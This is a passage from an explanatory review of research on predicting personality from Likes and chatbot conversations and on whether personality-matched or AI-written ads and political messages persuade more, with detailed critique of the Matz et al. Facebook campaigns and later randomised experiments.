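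A chatbot can also steer the conversation. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had people hold 20 short chats with Gemini 2.5 Flash and got correlations from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. With only 33 participants, these figures are very uncertain. The true correlation for agreeableness could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. The chats were also close to a spoken questionnaire. In one, the chatbot asked whether the person would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day.

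In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 users and trained a small language model to sort the users into three levels on each personality trait. The model beat random guessing in several cases but not all. For extraversion, it improved on the baseline by 44 percent when the chats concerned relationships and personal reflection. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that accuracy peaked at 61 percent, was poor for conscientiousness, and rose with longer chat histories.

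The chat-log result supports the idea that an assistant will judge its user's personality more accurately with every conversation, but the other evidence is mixed. Kosinski and colleagues found that each additional Like improved accuracy by less than the one before. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models fill in a Big Five questionnaire as if they were a particular user. Seeing that user's posts did not consistently help, and more text did not steadily reduce the error.

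The main obstacle may be that everyday writing often doesn't express traits clearly, rather than that models read it poorly. Wigler and colleagues had language models write life stories in character as 290 people, based on their questionnaire results. Other models, which saw only the stories, recovered the original scores with an average correlation of 0.75. Wigler and colleagues point out that this figure isn't comparable with results from real writing, because the stories were deliberately full of personality. But it suggests that models can pick up traits well when the text expresses them clearly.

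### Why accuracy drops outside the study

Testing a model on people it has not seen guards against overfitting, but those people usually come from the same pool as the people it was trained on. The volunteers in the 2013 study were about 26 years old on average, and 62 percent were women. All had chosen to use a personality app. A model that works on people like them may do worse on retired men in Iowa, who like different things for different reasons. The Information Commissioner had similar doubts about how well Cambridge Analytica's models worked on new people.

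Some of the links a model learns are also hard to explain, which makes them hard to rely on. Liking the "Curly Fries" page was one of the best predictors of high intelligence in the 2013 data. Nobody knows why, so it is unclear whether the link should hold in another country or five years later. Pages also go out of fashion, and a model has no weights for pages created after its data was collected. Its owner has to collect new questionnaires to keep the model current.

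People's traits change more slowly than the pages they like. GPT-4o and Gemini estimated extraversion from Facebook posts with low accuracy, but did no worse with older posts. Their combined correlation was 0.19 for posts from the year before the questionnaire and 0.21 for posts from a year earlier.

A language model used without extra training ("zero-shot") avoids some of these problems because it relies on what words mean rather than on which pages were popular, but it is less accurate. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that agreement with self-reports rose as researchers customised their models more, and was lowest for zero-shot use. Customising fits a model to particular questions and a particular group of people, so the most accurate models also stand to lose the most accuracy in a new setting.

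### How the questionnaire limits the prediction

People who take the same personality test twice get somewhat different scores. The correlation between the two attempts is the test's retest reliability, and it limits how accurately any method can predict the scores. If the reliability is *R* and the test's errors are random, even a perfect measure of the underlying trait will correlate only √*R* with the test score. *FACET* (2026), which predicts traits from life-story interviews, acknowledges this limit on its own results.

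A personality test's reliability can severely limit how well its scores can be predicted. In the 2013 study, the openness scale had a reliability of just 0.50, so no prediction could be expected to correlate with its scores above about 0.71. Kosinski and colleagues noted that their correlation of 0.43 was close to 0.50 and concluded that Likes were roughly as informative about openness as the test, but this is partly because the test was so noisy. For the other traits, the correlations were only about half the reliability. The correlation for extraversion was 0.40, which implies a reliability near 0.8 and a ceiling near 0.89, so removing the noise from the test would raise the correlation only to about 0.45. Longer questionnaires are more reliable still, and Wigler and colleagues cite reliabilities of 0.86 to 0.92 for one with 100 questions.

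Besides containing random error, a questionnaire records how people describe themselves. If a man thinks he is easygoing and everyone around him disagrees, a model whose rating matches theirs is marked wrong. Matšenas and colleagues call this kind of validation "inherently circular", since nobody can observe true personality directly. One solution is to check the scores against something other than a questionnaire, as Wright and colleagues did. They found that the language models' trait scores also predicted people's daily behaviour and mental health.

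### Predicting a trait and predicting what persuades

A persuader cannot tell from a trait score which message will work on someone. Kosinski and colleagues suggested that insurance ads might emphasise security to neurotic people and stress potential threats to emotionally stable ones. Nix's burglar ad did the opposite, stressing a threat to anxious people. Both ideas sound plausible, and an advertiser with a perfectly accurate neuroticism score still would not know which one to follow.

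The studies in this section mostly test how well personality can be inferred, not whether those inferences can be used to influence people. Desmarais reports that the chat-log researchers worry about "large-scale manipulation campaigns", but they measured how well a model could infer personality and did not try to influence anyone.

Only an experiment can show how people respond to different messages. A sender with enough experimental data might not need personality scores, because a model could learn to predict people's responses directly from their Likes or chats.

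## Do ads matched to personality sell more?

In the best-known field study of psychographic advertising, women who saw beauty ads matched to their likely personality bought about one and a half times as often as women who saw mismatched ads. Matching was only about 11 percent better than showing everyone the best single ad, and in another campaign in the same study it was no better. Facebook's algorithm also chose who saw each ad, so even the larger difference may not be due to personality.

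### What laboratory studies had found

In 2012 the psychologists Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen wrote five ads for the same mobile phone, one for each of the Big Five traits, and showed them to 324 people who had filled in a personality questionnaire. People liked an ad better the more closely it fitted their scores. In another laboratory experiment, a computer gave people advice in a style that did or did not match how dominant they were. People found the matching advice more credible and were more likely to change their minds after receiving it.

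A 2022 meta-analysis by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues pooled 702 experimental tests of messages matched to people's motives, such as their goals and values. It found that matching made messages more persuasive on average, by a small to moderate amount. This may be because matched messages win people over or because mismatched ones put them off. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (2025) tries to separate these two explanations.

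Laboratory volunteers also look at an ad because a researcher asks them to, while someone scrolling through Facebook has little reason to look at it. The volunteers then report what they think of the ad, but saying they might buy a phone is weak evidence that they would pay for one.

### Three campaigns on Facebook

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, tested personality-matched ads on real customers. Facebook let advertisers target people by their Likes but not by their personality, so the researchers used the myPersonality data, which paired users' Likes with their questionnaire scores, to calculate the average personality of the people who had liked each page. Fans of "Stargate" and "Computers" were more introverted than average, and fans of "Making People Laugh" and the band Slightly Stoopid were more extraverted.

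The researchers then typed a handful of such Likes into Facebook's advertising tool as interests. Anyone connected with at least one of them joined the audience, so the targeting relied on a single Like per person, and the researchers never learned who anyone was. (This is more or less the method that Kogan said would have served a campaign better than his own data.)

A single Like is a weak guide to personality. In the first campaign, people with the Likes used to find introverts scored an average of only 0.20 standard deviations below the mean on extraversion, while people with the Likes used to find extraverts averaged 0.54 above it. If scores follow a bell curve with the usual spread, about 58 percent of the people targeted as introverts were more introverted than average, and about 71 percent of those targeted as extraverts were more extraverted than average.

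The first campaign, Study 1, advertised a British beauty retailer to women aged 18 to 40. Professional designers made five ads for introverts and five for extraverts, and a panel of 38 women confirmed that the two sets came across differently. The Psychologist quotes the tagline "Beauty doesn't have to shout" from the introvert set and "Dance like no one's watching, but they totally are" from the extravert set. Both audiences received both sets, which gave four combinations of ad and audience. Over seven days the ads reached 3.1 million women, who clicked 10,346 times and made 390 purchases.

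In Study 2, the researchers promoted a crossword app in the United States and targeted people by openness instead of extraversion. They identified conventional people through Likes such as "Farm Town" and open-minded people through Likes such as "Philosophy", and made one ad for each group. This campaign was far smaller, reaching 84,176 people, of whom 500 installed the app.

Study 3 had only one audience. A games company already advertised its bubble-shooting puzzle to women over 35 who were connected with similar games. The researchers inferred from those games that the audience leaned introverted, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They compared the company's usual text ("Ready? FIRE!") with a gentler one ("Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?"). Of the people who saw the gentler text, 0.37 percent installed the game, compared with 0.32 percent of those who saw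 the usual one.

In the three studies, ads matched to personality led to "up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases" than mismatched or unpersonalised ads, according to the paper's abstract.

### How much did matching add to the best ad?

In Study 1, 0.0151 percent of the women who saw a matched ad bought something, compared with 0.0098 percent of those who saw a mismatched one. The "50%" comes from the ratio of these rates, 1.54. The difference between them is about 53 purchases per million women reached.

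Matz and colleagues did not compare matching with sending everyone the same ad, but simple arithmetic on their published table allows it. These are the purchases per million women reached:

| Audience | Introverted ads | Extraverted ads |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted | 159 | 81 |
| Extraverted | 114 | 144 |
| Average of the two audiences | 136 | 113 |

The introverted ads were the best single set to show everyone, at 136 purchases per million. Showing each audience its matched ads produced 159 and 144 purchases per million, an average of about 151. Targeting therefore added about 15 purchases per million, or 11 percent. The gain is about 22 percent over picking one of the two sets at random for everyone, and the published 54 percent over deliberately showing each audience the wrong ads.

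Even the 11 percent is uncertain. Introverts get the introverted ads under either plan, so all of the gain comes from the extraverted audience, where 117 women bought after seeing the extraverted ads and 90 after seeing the introverted ones. With so few purchases, the gain across both audiences could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 33 per million, even if the ads had been randomly assigned. An advertiser would also have had to run a test beforehand to learn that the introverted ads would do better overall.

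By the paper's figures, matched advertising cost about £8.06 per purchase, and using only the introverted ads would have cost about £8.91. Saving 85 pence per purchase is worthwhile for a retailer that advertises on a large scale. In this campaign, which cost about £3,800 in total, the savings would hardly have covered the cost of designing a second set of ads.

In Study 2 the best single ad did at least as well as matching. Here are the installs per thousand people reached, worked out in the same way:

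| Audience | Low-openness ad | High-openness ad |
|---|---|---|
| Low openness | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| High openness | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Average of the two audiences | 7.5 | 4.5 |

The ad written for conventional people did much better with them than the ad written for open-minded people. It also did slightly better with open-minded people, though that difference could easily be chance. Sending everyone the ad for conventional people gives 7.5 installs per thousand, and matching gives 7.2. Matz and colleagues correctly reported that people who saw a matched ad were about 1.3 times as likely to install the app as people who saw a mismatched one, but the mismatched group's install rate was low mostly because its conventional members saw the ad that did worse with both groups.

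Both campaigns showed a statistically significant interaction between ad and audience, which was the test the researchers had chosen. In Study 1, the introverted ads sold 1.95 times as well as the extraverted ads among introverts, but only 0.79 times as well among extraverts. The first figure is about 2.5 times the second. If one set of ads were better designed and sold better by the same factor in both audiences, that factor would cancel out of this ratio, as would any difference in how much the two audiences shop. The interaction is therefore good evidence that each set of ads did relatively better in the audience it was matched to, and chance is a very unlikely explanation.

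Study 2 also had a clear interaction. The low-openness ad was 2.3 times as effective as the other ad among conventional people and 1.1 times as effective among open-minded people. Because it worked better for both audiences, there was nothing to gain by showing them different ads. Differences in how audiences respond to ads therefore aren't enough on their own to produce a gain from targeting.

### Who decided which women saw which ad?

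Facebook chose who saw each ad within the audiences that the researchers had defined. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected to this in a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the study. They wrote that the researchers had used Facebook's standard advertising platform and had not randomly assigned people to ads, so the researchers could not attribute the differences in sales to the ads.

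The problem comes from how Facebook sells advertising space. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), most of them employees of Facebook's owner Meta, describe the process in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. Each time a user is about to see an ad, the ads aimed at that user compete in an auction. The winner depends partly on the bid and partly on the algorithm's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking or buying. Two ads with the same target audience and budget can therefore reach quite different people.

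An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an audience contains keen shoppers, who make 300 purchases per million people whichever ad they see, and casual shoppers, who make 50. The algorithm delivers one ad to a group that is 40 percent keen shoppers and the other to a group that is 20 percent keen shoppers. The first ad will get 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 50 = 150 purchases per million, and the second will get 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 50 = 100. This gap is almost the same as the one between matched and mismatched ads in Study 1, even though the content of the ads has no effect in the example.

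Braun and Schwartz (2021) use a mathematical model in *The A/B Test Deception* to show that the confound can even make the better ad look worse. If the second ad in the example sold 10 more per million than the first to both keen and casual shoppers, its overall rate would be 0.2 × 310 + 0.8 × 60 = 110 per million, still below the first ad's 150. Statisticians call this a Simpson's reversal, and an advertiser who sees only the totals cannot detect it.

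The study showed signs of uneven delivery. Braun and Schwartz recount that the letter showed the mix of ages and genders differed between ads. The table for Study 2 shows that the high-openness ad reached 8,926 conventional people, while the low-openness ad reached 18,210. Spending also differed, at roughly $100 for the first ad and $240 for the second, which may explain this gap in reach.

The letter cited research on Facebook ads that one of its writers had helped carry out, to show how badly non-random comparisons can go wrong. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2016) used 12 randomised advertising experiments to check whether the usual statistical adjustments would have given the same answers without the randomisation. A later version covering 15 experiments (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023) reports that these methods overestimated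 the ads' effects, and that in half of the studies the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of three.

An error of that size would more than account for a ratio of 1.54, but the error in the Matz study was probably smaller. Measuring an ad's effect without randomisation means comparing people who saw it with people who did not, and those groups can differ in ways such as how often they go online. Everyone in the Matz study had seen some ad from the campaign, so its groups were probably more alike.

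In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such algorithms could threaten the validity of field studies, but argued that the algorithm was unlikely to explain their pattern of results. An algorithm that found better customers for the introverted ads in every audience could not have produced the crossover in Study 1. The original paper also reports that the results held after adjusting for age in Study 1 and for age and gender in Study 2.

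The click rates in Study 1 also support them somewhat. If the algorithm had been showing the matched ads to more receptive people, those ads would probably have drawn more clicks, but matched and unmatched ads had the same click rate, 0.33 percent. The campaign also gave the algorithm little data on who would buy, with only 390 purchases spread over four combinations of ad and audience.

This evidence is not conclusive, though. Facebook's predictions also use people's activity elsewhere on the platform, and a person can be likely to buy without being especially likely to click. More importantly, the interaction test cancels out only the advantages that an ad has in every audience. The algorithm tries to show each ad to the best viewers within each audience, and it may find them more successfully when the ad suits the audience. That would produce an interaction because the people who saw matched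 ads would already have been more likely to buy.

The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. The two audiences in Study 1 differed by 0.74 standard deviations in average extraversion, and the relative sales of the two sets of ads changed by a factor of 2.5. If extraversion alone caused this, a difference of one full standard deviation would change them by a factor of about 3.4. This is a rough estimate, but it is a remarkably strong influence for one trait to have on which beauty ad works. It seems more likely that the groups also differed in other ways. The researchers had chosen Likes that were roughly neutral on the other four traits, but women who liked "Computers" may still differ from those who liked "Making People Laugh" in age, income or shopping habits.

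### Clicks and the quality of the ads

In a separate 2018 letter to the journal, marketing researchers Sharp, Danenberg and Bellman questioned the click results and the quality of the ads. Matz and colleagues replied that the effects of psychological targeting were robust.

Oddly, matching made no difference to clicks in Study 1, so the whole effect on sales appeared after the click. About 4.6 purchases followed every hundred clicks on a matched ad, compared with 3.0 for a mismatched one, even though all the ads were for the same shop. Introverts clicked on the extraverted ads slightly more often than on the introverted ones, and then bought half as much. The matched ads may have attracted fewer idle clicks and more from women who wanted the product, but the theory of matching did not predict that, and a difference in who saw the ads would explain the sales difference equally well.

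Study 2 showed nearly the opposite. Open-minded people clicked on the ad written for them more often than on the other ad (1.46 percent against 1.06 percent), and conventional people also clicked more often on theirs. Measured by clicks, matching beat the best single ad by about 14 percent. But only a third of the clicks on the high-openness ad led to an install, compared with more than half of those on the low-openness ad, so matching had no advantage in installs.

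| | Matched compared with mismatched | Matched compared with the best single ad |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, clicks | no difference | no gain |
| Study 1, purchases | 54% more | 11% more |
| Study 2, clicks | 38% more | 14% more |
| Study 2, installs | 31% more | no gain |

The paper calculates its published figures of "38%" and "31%" as odds ratios. Matz and colleagues reasonably give purchases more weight than clicks in Study 1, because the advertiser earns money from sales. By the same standard, installs should count for more than clicks in Study 2, but installs show no gain over the better ad.

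The objection about quality is strongest against Study 3. The study had only one audience, so its main result can't show whether the gentler text worked because it suited introverts or because it was better written. Perhaps most people, introverted or not, would prefer a text about winding down with a puzzle to one that tells them to "FIRE!". The researchers give evidence in an appendix that general appeal was not the only reason, but it may still have been part of the reason.

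Studies 1 and 2 are less vulnerable to this problem because each audience received both kinds of ad. But Study 2 tested only one crossword-app ad for each level of openness, so its results reflect those two ads as much as they reflect openness. A different designer might have written a high-openness ad that open-minded people preferred, in which case matching would have worked, or one that did even worse.

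### What later research on Facebook's tests found

Researchers have learned much more about uneven ad delivery since the letters. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) showed that Facebook's delivery can skew who sees an ad in ways the advertiser did not intend. This skew is a concern for housing and job ads as well as for experiments.

Facebook offers advertisers an A/B test, which randomly divides users into those who may see ad A and those who may see ad B. But the algorithm then chooses, separately for each ad, which of those users actually see it. Braun (2024), in *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research*, argues that such tests on targeted platforms are not randomised experiments and cannot separate the effect of an ad from the effect of the targeting. Braun and Schwartz say the Matz campaigns used Facebook's experimentation tools, whereas the letter says they used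 the standard ones, but the objection holds in either case.

Burtch and colleagues measured how unevenly ads were delivered in 181,890 A/B tests from 2025. They used 14 ordinary characteristics, such as age and language, and the 72 numbers Meta's system uses to summarise a person for advertising to compare the people who saw each ad. In many tests, advertisers had deliberately given the two ads different audiences or budgets, so the 46,912 tests that kept the audience, budget, bidding and goal the same are more informative. In those tests, 14 percent of the comparisons still differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations when advertisers had asked Facebook to find people who would buy or sign up, compared with 5 percent when they had asked only for awareness of the ad.

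The "introverted" audience in Study 1 was also 0.2 standard deviations from average extraversion, so the algorithm can create differences between two groups of viewers about as large as some of the personality differences that the study relied on. It may not have done so in Study 1, which ran years earlier on an older system.

An advertiser can compare the viewers of two ads only by age and gender, because Facebook doesn't report their other characteristics. Burtch and colleagues found that when the viewers differed even modestly in age and gender, they tended to differ in the unreported characteristics too. The age and gender imbalance that Eckles and colleagues found therefore suggests that the viewers may also have differed in other ways, and adjusting for age and gender would not necessarily remove those differences.

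Researchers disagree about whether careful settings can solve the problem. Burtch and colleagues found no sign of imbalance in tests where the ads differed only in their image, Facebook aimed simply to reach people, and almost nobody saw an ad twice. Only three tests in their main sample met all these conditions, though they found 17 more by searching a longer period. One of the researchers also ran a test of five ads designed this way, with similarly good results. They still advise against treating any A/B test as definitive. Their employer has an interest in defending the tool, but they also published the clearest evidence of its limits.

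Facebook also has a tool that avoids the confound, called a lift test. The algorithm picks viewers as usual, but Facebook then withholds the ad from a random group of them and shows them the next ad in the queue. Burtch and colleagues examined 3,204 lift tests and found that the two groups of viewers were alike. A lift test measures the effect of one ad on the people the algorithm chose for it. Matz and colleagues could have used one to estimate how many of the 390 purchases would have happened without any ads. But comparing two ads this way would still compare their effects on different people, so it would not isolate the effect of matching.

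Why matched ads sold more may not matter to a retailer. Braun and Schwartz (2025), in *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?*, tell advertisers to keep using A/B tests if they only want to predict which ad will do best on the same platform with the same settings. If the algorithm shows matched ads to better customers, the retailer still gets the sales. On that view, the 54 percent describes how the ads performed on Facebook that week, and the 11 percent is a fair guess at what matching was worth.

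That is not enough to establish whether fitting a message to a person's psychology makes it more persuasive, because other settings may not have the algorithm. The laboratory results make such an effect plausible, and the crossover in Study 1 is what one would expect if it exists. But the field study cannot show how large the effect is, or that personality caused it. Showing this requires randomly assigning individuals to messages, as later experiments have done.

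Matz and colleagues consider their results a conservative estimate, since they knew only one Like about each person and a full profile would be more accurate. That is reasonable for Study 1, where each audience bought more from the ads matched to it, but less so for Study 2. If the preference for one ad over the other changes steadily with openness, the high-openness ad would have done better only among people more than about three-quarters of a standard deviation above average, or roughly the most open fifth of the population. Knowing everyone's exact score would have helped only with that fifth, and only slightly for most of them. The advertiser would probably have gained more from a better ad for open-minded people.

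## Do randomised tests of personality-matched messages find the same effect?

When researchers rather than an algorithm decide who sees which message, people still tend to rate messages matched to their personality as slightly more persuasive. The results are weaker and less consistent when researchers ask how people would vote or what they would pay. None of these experiments recorded an actual vote or purchase, and nearly all compared matched messages with mismatched ones.

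### Ratings of persuasiveness

For *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon and colleagues took ten real political ads that had run on Facebook in Britain. A language model scored each ad's text for how much it should appeal to people high in openness. Participants rated all ten ads from 1 to 5 and filled in an openness questionnaire. The researchers then put both sets of scores on a common scale, in standard deviations, and measured the distance between them:

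mismatch = |person's openness − ad's openness|

For each extra standard deviation of mismatch, ratings fell by 0.07 points among the first 440 people and by 0.08 points among another 804.

Next, the researchers had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite ads in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. About 800 people rated each model's ads, seeing a randomly chosen version of each ad. The effect shrank to 0.01 points for GPT-3, which was not statistically significant, and 0.03 for ChatGPT.

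The models may have written less distinctive ads. But the original ads also promoted different causes, and open-minded people, who tend to be more liberal, may have preferred some of them for their politics. Comparing two versions of the same ad removes most of that problem because both promote the same cause.

Carrella and colleagues used the same collection of ads but recruited only people in the top or bottom 30 percent for openness. Each person rated five ads suited to the opposite end of the scale and ten suited to their own. Five of those ten, picked at random, came with a popup warning that the ad might be microtargeted. These were the average ratings:

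| | Mismatched ads | Matched ads | Matched ads with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (666 people) | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| Study 2a (432 people) | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| Study 2b (669 people) | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

The ads in the first column, which the paper calls "non-targeted", were written in a style meant for the opposite kind of person, so the gap does not show that matched ads work better than ordinary ones. Even the matched ads averaged below 3, the midpoint of the scale.

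Carrella and colleagues class the effect of the warnings as practically zero in all three studies because it fell within 0.126 points of zero. However, the advantage of matching was only 0.15 to 0.21 points. By the paper's main estimates, the warning removed about an eighth of that advantage in Study 1, a fifth in Study 2a and more than a third in Study 2b, although only the Study 2b reduction was statistically significant. Participants also knew that the researchers had learned their personality from surveys they had willingly answered. People might react more strongly to a warning about a company that had inferred their personality without their knowledge.

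Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, also found that disclosure had no clear effect. They told some participants that an AI had written the ads, and others that it had also tailored them to different personalities. Neither group's preferences differed significantly from those of people who were told nothing.

That experiment was one of seven, with 1,788 participants in total, in which GPT-3 or ChatGPT wrote messages from very short prompts. For example, researchers asked for an iPhone ad for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". In the early experiments, people saw both versions and marked which they found more effective. Their preferences matched their extraversion and openness fairly reliably, their conscientiousness only sometimes, and their agreeableness not at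 all. With speeches on climate change, matching worked for people who valued loyalty, fairness or authority, but not for those who valued care or purity. Across the paper, 30 of 33 effects went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

Newer experiments suggest why the results are so uneven. In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) had GPT-4 write messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination for 189 people in China. Matching worked in only one of four combinations of trait and topic. When the researchers read the messages, they found that GPT-4 had changed the argument as well as the style. The smartwatch ad for people low in openness described health data and payments, while the one for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and hardly mentioned what it did.

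They then told the model which product features every version had to cover. In two further experiments with 429 people, matching worked in most cases, with differences of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations between people high and low in a trait. But many topics also had a version that people preferred regardless of personality. For a music festival, the average preference for the extraverted ad was at least 0.65 standard deviations from neutral. Even if matching had its largest effect there, the more introverted half would have been only about 0.34 below that average, so they too would have preferred the extraverted ad, and sending them the "matched" one would have been a mistake.

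Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, had 90 people evaluate messages encouraging exercise, which language models had written with or without Big Five personality data. People's evaluations were more strongly associated with how many personality-aligned messages they saw than with whether a particular message was aligned. With so few people, this only tentatively suggests that a single matched message may not stand out much.

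### Feelings, voting intentions and money

For *Inside the Voter's Mind*, Krotzek (2019) wrote five Facebook-style ads for a fictional congressional candidate in Oregon, one for each Big Five trait, and showed each of 199 Americans one ad at random. The match score was the person's score, from 1 to 5, on the trait their ad targeted. Each extra point raised feelings towards the candidate by 3.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, or about 15 points from the worst match to the best. The effect on the stated chance of ever voting for the candidate was only 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and was not statistically significant.

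The effect on feelings could plausibly be as small as 0.1 or as large as 7.2 points per point of match, and the study was too small to rule out a useful effect on voting. The match score is also flawed, because an agreeable person who saw the agreeableness ad counted as well matched, but agreeable people may feel warmly towards any candidate.

Zarouali and colleagues did find an effect on voting intentions in *Using a personality-profiling algorithm to investigate political microtargeting* (2022). Participants in their experiments wrote a message on a mock social network, and an algorithm used the text to classify them as introverted or extraverted. They then saw an ad that either matched or didn't match that classification. DutchNews' *Micro-targeting can influence voting choice, UvA research project shows* (2020) describes two of the ads, both for the right-wing VVD party. The ad for extraverts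 claimed that the country's security was better than ever, and the one for introverts claimed it was at risk.

The matched ads worked better, but they promoted parties that already fitted the participants' political leanings. Tom Dobber, one of the researchers, told a Dutch broadcaster that microtargeting could give a voter the final push towards a party but could not get a VVD member to vote for the green party GroenLinks.

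A later Amsterdam experiment with 280 people, *Personality and susceptibility to political microtargeting* (2024), compared rational and emotional political ads for people who rely more on thinking or on feeling. Matching the ad to the person improved voting intentions and attitudes to the party when researchers measured this trait with a questionnaire, but they found no significant effect when an algorithm inferred it. Most of the experiments that found an advantage for matching relied on questionnaire answers, which a campaign would not have.

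In *Is Personality Key?*, Decker and Krämer (2023) tested matching ads to people's personalities separately from matching them to people's opinions. They invented a German party and randomly showed 368 people ads in an outgoing or a reserved style, which either agreed or disagreed with their views on environmental policy. Extraverts liked the outgoing ads better and introverts the reserved ones, but matching ads to personality had no significant effect on what people thought of the party or whether they would vote for it. Agreement had a much larger effect, raising ratings of the ads by 0.7 to 0.9 points out of 5. For ads in the outgoing style, it also raised opinions of the party and voting intentions by about 0.6.

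The ChatGPT experiments by Matz and colleagues used willingness to pay as a stand-in for behaviour. In one experiment, 192 people read several iPhone ads. For each standard deviation increase in extraversion, people were willing to pay about $33 more for the phone after reading the ad written for extraverts, adjusting for what they would pay after reading the other ads. But people who see several versions can compare them and perhaps guess what the researchers want. In a later experiment, each of 320 people saw only one iPhone ad and one climate speech. Matching still raised their ratings, but it had no significant effect on what they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

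Unlike most of these studies, the last experiment in that paper compared matched messages with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote ads for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers, tailored to each person's most distinctive trait. The 297 participants also rated an ad written without any information about them. People who saw a personalised ad first said they would spend an average of $117 more on the trip than people who saw a generic ad first, on a scale that went up to $2,000. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about $5 to $230. The gain for the sneakers was $5 and not statistically significant.

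The Rome result is the best evidence here that a matched message works better than a neutral one, but personality may not be the reason. The generic prompt asked only for "a short ad", and a prompt that describes a particular kind of reader may produce an ad that everyone finds livelier. To test this, the researchers would have had to show some people an ad tailored to somebody else.

### Why an ad that sounds persuasive may not change minds

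People can rate an ad without changing their views. Suppose supporters of a new bypass rate every ad in favour of it 4 out of 5, and opponents rate every such ad 2. The ratings will correlate perfectly with people's opinions about the bypass even if no ad has changed anyone's mind.

This is a problem for the main defence of ratings. Simchon and colleagues defend ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between rated persuasiveness and people's attitudes or intentions. The bypass example would produce an even higher correlation. Critics cited by Carrella and colleagues likewise argue that a link between one person's rating and that person's attitude does not show that the highest-rated ad will persuade the most people.

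Carrella and colleagues also cite some evidence on the other side, a randomised study in which anti-vaping ads that people rated as more persuasive later left them less susceptible to vaping. Their own scale asked whether people found the ad persuasive, liked it and would click on its link. Those answers may be useful to an advertiser who wants clicks, but they do not measure a change in political opinion.

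A better test would ask for people's opinions before and after the message, or compare their opinions with those of a random group that saw no message. None of these experiments had such a group, so they cannot show how much even a matched ad changed anyone's views. Krotzek's study and Decker and Krämer's study partly avoided the problem by inventing the candidate or party, so nobody had a prior opinion of it. In both studies, matching improved people's feelings or immediate reactions but did not clearly affect their voting intentions. *Sensed but Not Told* cites a similar result from conversations about charity, in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations.

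### From a fraction of a point to thousands of voters

Simchon and colleagues acknowledge that their effects are small but argue that they matter at scale. In a simulation, they estimate that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000 who saw the ads. Going from the worst possible match to the best would persuade 11,405 more.

These figures depend on counting someone as persuaded when their rating of the ad passes 3, the midpoint of the scale. If ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 1.26, which is roughly what Carrella and colleagues found, about 40.6 percent of them are above 3. Raising everyone's rating by 0.08 points increases that share to 43.1 percent, or about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. The newly "persuaded" people were already just below 3, and their ratings rose by only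 0.08 points.

With the 0.03-point effect of ChatGPT's ads, the same calculation gives about 900 people. The warning popup in Study 2b lowered ratings by about 0.06 points, which would mean nearly 2,000 fewer people persuaded per 100,000. Yet Carrella and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the earlier paper, treat that effect as practically zero because it is below their threshold of 0.126 points. The 0.08-point gain from matching is also below that threshold.

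The estimate of 2,490 also assumes that the campaign knows everyone's openness exactly and has an ad to suit each level. The larger figure compares perfect targeting with the worst possible targeting. Either number would translate into votes only if people who rate an ad above 3 vote differently, the effect lasts until election day, and the other side's ads do not cancel it.

Matz and colleagues extrapolate differently, from single messages to the hundreds of ads people see each day, and call the potential influence of personalised AI messages "unprecedented". Repetition might strengthen the effect, but many of those ads compete, and much of the advantage could disappear if every advertiser personalises. The paper's experiments did not test repeated exposure or competing ads.

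Simchon and colleagues are right that small effects can decide close elections. If one in ten of their 2,490 people per 100,000 switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by about 500 votes, or half a percentage point, which is more than the winning margin in some elections. But the one in ten is hypothetical, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the real share is one in ten, one in a thousand or zero.

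## How much does choosing a message for each voter add over the single best message?

In the best-known test, choosing each person's political ad by one attribute, such as their party, worked about 70 percent better than showing everyone the best single ad. The gain came mainly from one of the two policies in the study, and using more attributes did not increase it. Experiments with presidential ads give less reason to expect a large gain, perhaps because voters already know a lot about the candidates.

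### One attribute did as well as several

Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg, Luke Hewitt, Adam Berinsky and David Rand ran the test in 2022 and published it in 2023 as *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. MIT News reports that the test covered two policies, the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021 and universal basic income, and that in the first phase more than 23,000 people either got basic information about a policy or watched one of many video ads about it. The results showed which ad worked best on average and provided the data for a machine-learning model to predict which ad would work best on which kind of person.

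More than 5,000 people took part in the second phase. Some again got only the basic information. The others saw a random ad, the best ad from the first phase, or the ad the model picked for them. The researchers also varied how many personal characteristics the model could use, from one to four.

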